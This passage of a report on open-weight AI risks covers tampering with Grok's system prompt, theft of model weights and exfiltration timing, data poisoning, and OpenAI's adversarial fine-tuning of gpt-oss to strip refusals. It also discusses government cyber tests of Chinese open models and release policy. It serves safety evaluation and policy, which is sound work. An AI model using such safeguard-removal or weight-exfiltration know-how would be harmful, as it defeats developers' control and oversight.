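However, the public had to take xAI's word for what had happened. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company didn't disclose who was responsible or how that person had gained such extensive access. When heise online looked at the published prompts, it found mainly technical instructions and no evidence of the manipulation. Publishing prompts would reveal a change only if xAI published the one Grok was actually using, and outsiders can't check whether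 it does.

Users can't tell from a false answer whether a planted instruction, a poisoned document or an ordinary confabulation caused it. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the 14 May change was the reason.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do anything that someone who downloads an open model can, including removing its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes three leading developers that added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out the models' misuse in making biological weapons. A stolen copy would lack any of those safeguards that run outside the model.

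The standard reference on preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of whom worked at RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. It then sets out five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, summarises three of them:

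| Security level | What the developer can defend against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 5 | A state that has made the developer a priority target |

Level 5 is extremely demanding because, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, attackers at that level have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The standard is still in its first revision, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that American developers have not yet reached it.

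It is hard to tell how close they have come, because the information isn't public. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave only her own estimate. Developers have a good reason for keeping the details private, since a full account of their defences would help an attacker. But this means that others must take a claim of strong security largely on trust, unless the developer lets an independent auditor inspect its systems. A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence of security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may not notice.

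The size of the weights gives the provider some protection. Copying 750 gigabytes, roughly the size of GLM-5.2, over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 17 hours. If the provider limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take almost 70 days, giving the provider far more time to notice. The limit doesn't help if an employee can carry the weights out of the building. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common.

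An attacker might instead steal the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. Someone who steals only the methods still has to pay for the training, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run stolen weights.

### Attackers, costs and repairs

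| | Who could do it | What it takes | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | A customer with access | Less than 20 cents of training in 2023, plus an account that qualifies | Yes, by withdrawing that customer's version |
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text gets into the training set | 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, plus a way to get them included | Yes, but it may have to retrain the model |
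| Changed instructions or weights | An employee, or someone with an employee's access | Little money, but privileged access and a way past review | Yes, often within hours, by restoring an earlier version |
| Theft | A criminal group, an insider or a state | More at each security level, with no reliable public price | No |

Theft is the hardest of these attacks to carry out against a well-defended provider and the only one that permanently removes the provider's control. It therefore deserves the most spending on prevention, particularly for a model that could help someone make a weapon. For the other attacks, quick detection matters more, because a repair can't take back answers people have already read or instructions they have already saved.

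How fast a provider reacts depends partly on how odd the tampered answers look. Grok's users noticed within hours because it kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. A model altered to give the wrong birthday for one obscure chemist could go undetected for years.

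## How can a developer test for tampering before releasing weights?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can tamper with the model itself, measure the dangerous abilities of the result, and compare them with what people can already get elsewhere. Researchers call this worst-case evaluation. Ordinary safety tests measure how often the released model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about a copy that someone has modified to stop refusing.

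In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially as a worst-case evaluation. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

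The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, by rewarding it for complying. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, with 264 security puzzles. They didn't try to maximise its ability to improve AI systems, the third area that OpenAI tracks for severe risks, because they considered the model far from dangerous there.

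OpenAI's internal rules set a "High" level of risk in each area. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team compared the tampered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model.

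| Biology test | Tampered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
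| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Tampering raised scores most where the released model had refused. On the long-answer test, the score rose from zero to above the experts' level of about 20%. The tampered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even with extra training on that task. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

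Training for hacking had little effect. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a puzzle within k attempts as:

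chance = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = kᵅ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If p is 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64% when the attempts are independent (α = 1), but only about 20% when α is 0.5. From the model's scores, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would risk detection.

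OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group concluded the tampered model didn't reach High in either area. The company released the weights in August 2025.

The study also found that data filtering had little apparent effect on gpt-oss's biology scores. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from the pretraining text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Filtering had a strong effect in *Deep Ignorance*. The results may differ because halving a dataset leaves a lot to learn from, but Casper and colleagues note that developers seldom report how much they filtered.

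### What outside reviewers criticised

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI's changes included adding training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and rechecking the test of published procedures. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance.

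METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them.

The result can depend on the choice of threshold. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A developer could therefore report that its model exceeds experts or falls short of them. METR also points out that o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on published procedures, seemed especially important to the classification. One reviewer recommended dropping that test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI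 kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR's review didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also didn't consider a better-funded group, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

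Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. The "worst case" in such a study is the worst result one team achieved. TamperBench tries to reduce this limitation by searching many combinations of settings.

### How small steps can add up

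OpenAI gave particular weight to marginal risk, the added danger of a release. Ideally, the comparison would be:

added ability = new model after tampering − best existing model after tampering

Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to fine-tune the other models, so they compared a tampered gpt-oss with the others as released. Suppose a tampered new model scores 50, and an existing model scores 45 as released but would score 49 after tampering. The comparison would show an increase of 5 points when the true increase is 1. Overstating the new model's marginal risk is a cautious error, but the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the existing models would be after tampering.

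A limit on marginal risk can still let total risk rise a lot over time. If the best open model scores 40 and each developer may exceed the current best by 5 points, six releases can bring the score to 70. If a model that scores 70 gives a novice serious help with a weapon, the sixth release provides that help even though every developer followed the rule.

The baseline for comparison also rises as developers release more capable open models. OpenAI's study began with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. OpenAI concluded that these two were already good enough that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the most dangerous biological abilities of open models.

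Supporters of marginal risk can reply that it measures a release's actual effect. If a criminal can already get the same help from Kimi K2, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of a useful model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly argues that evaluators should ask how a model changes a credible path to harm, which a test score alone doesn't show.

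This reply is convincing for a single release if the alternatives are equivalent. But two models with the same score may not be equally useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out differences in ease of fine-tuning and hallucination rate. A model that invents steps in a laboratory procedure, for example, could waste an attacker's time. A closed alternative also differs from an open one because its provider can later fix or withdraw it.

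Developers who release a series of models also need a fixed risk limit that doesn't rise when competitors release riskier models. Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, to avoid a gradual climb to a dangerous level.

### What governments tested in 2026

Casper and colleagues' finding about gpt-oss predates DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese developers of those models ran tampering tests. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the developer, Z.ai, had reported no results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent.

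CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what someone could get through prompts. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so a detailed confabulation could count as a detailed answer.

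The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking ability. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of subjects.

The two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. Moonshot, the developer, had launched the model a week earlier and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

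| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for developing exploits | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks in which the exploit gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 11 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of this work, and the model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on.

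These tests don't replace a worst-case evaluation. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full hacking ability and thinks it probably underestimated it slightly. The underestimate may well be small, because the models rarely refused and OpenAI's tampering added little to the hacking ability of gpt-oss. In biology, tampering took gpt-oss from refusing every question on one test to outscoring experts, so testing only the released version could miss much more.

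Cheap models also let attackers afford repeated attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The average result of a single run doesn't account for these extra attempts.

### Releasing in stages and tracing copies

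The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers widen access in stages and watch for misuse at each one. A developer might start with selected testers, then offer the model through an API, and publish the weights last. In the institute's view, the two most important precautions for open releases are filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access to its weights, including through adversarial fine-tuning.

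Before releasing weights, a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API as a trial. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer would have reason not to restrict customers' data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights. But an attacker who knows the weights will be released can wait for them, so the trial may miss some attacks.

Other stages would give users only part of a model. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some layers on its own computers while the user runs the rest. The two sides have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Researchers also don't yet know how easily a user could reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could in theory let people run a model without seeing its weights, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

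After release, developers can try to trace modified copies with a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model. If the watermark depends on the software that chooses each token, a user can switch it off, so more durable watermarks are built into the weights. Statistical tests can also compare two sets of weights to determine whether one model descends from the other.

Tracing could help a model-sharing site recognise altered copies of a model it has banned, or help investigators find where a harmful model came from. The UK AI Security Institute compares it to fingerprinting, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. Tracing can't stop someone from using a private copy. The main obstacle is getting model-sharing sites to adopt it.

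### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether their weights are open or closed. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Providers of those models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include fine-tuning.

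A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, advises providers on how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on an open model, because the provider can't easily monitor it after release. The paper reports no comparable American law at the time, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI focused on matters such as content control and users' rights.

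### Should developers publish the weights?

Supporters of open release cite privacy, independent research and a wider spread of power as benefits. UK AISI adds that users can depend on an open model because no provider can change or withdraw it. The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run, but they found little direct evidence of economic benefits from advanced open-weight models.

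Those who favour restriction emphasise that a developer can release a withheld model later but can't undo a release. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models hadn't caused widespread catastrophic harm at the time of writing, but warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The UK AI Security Institute lists keeping the weights closed among the strong defences for models with the most dangerous abilities.

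Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which the evidence about each model determines how open it should be. A developer might publish a model that stays well below a danger threshold after tampering, give vetted researchers access to one near the threshold, and keep one above it behind an API. This depends on worst-case tests that outsiders trust and thresholds they can see, which OpenAI's study didn't fully provide. Developers also need to agree, because a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish may resemble one that another publishes with little testing.

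That agreement would have to include China, where several leading open models come from. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary there too. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that nobody could enforce a ban, so governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards.

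If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders with access to the closed models have that long to find and fix security flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Delaying the release of an open model would lengthen that period, even if it couldn't prevent a similar release later. Casper and Mindermann also recommend defences that work regardless of which model an attacker has, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.
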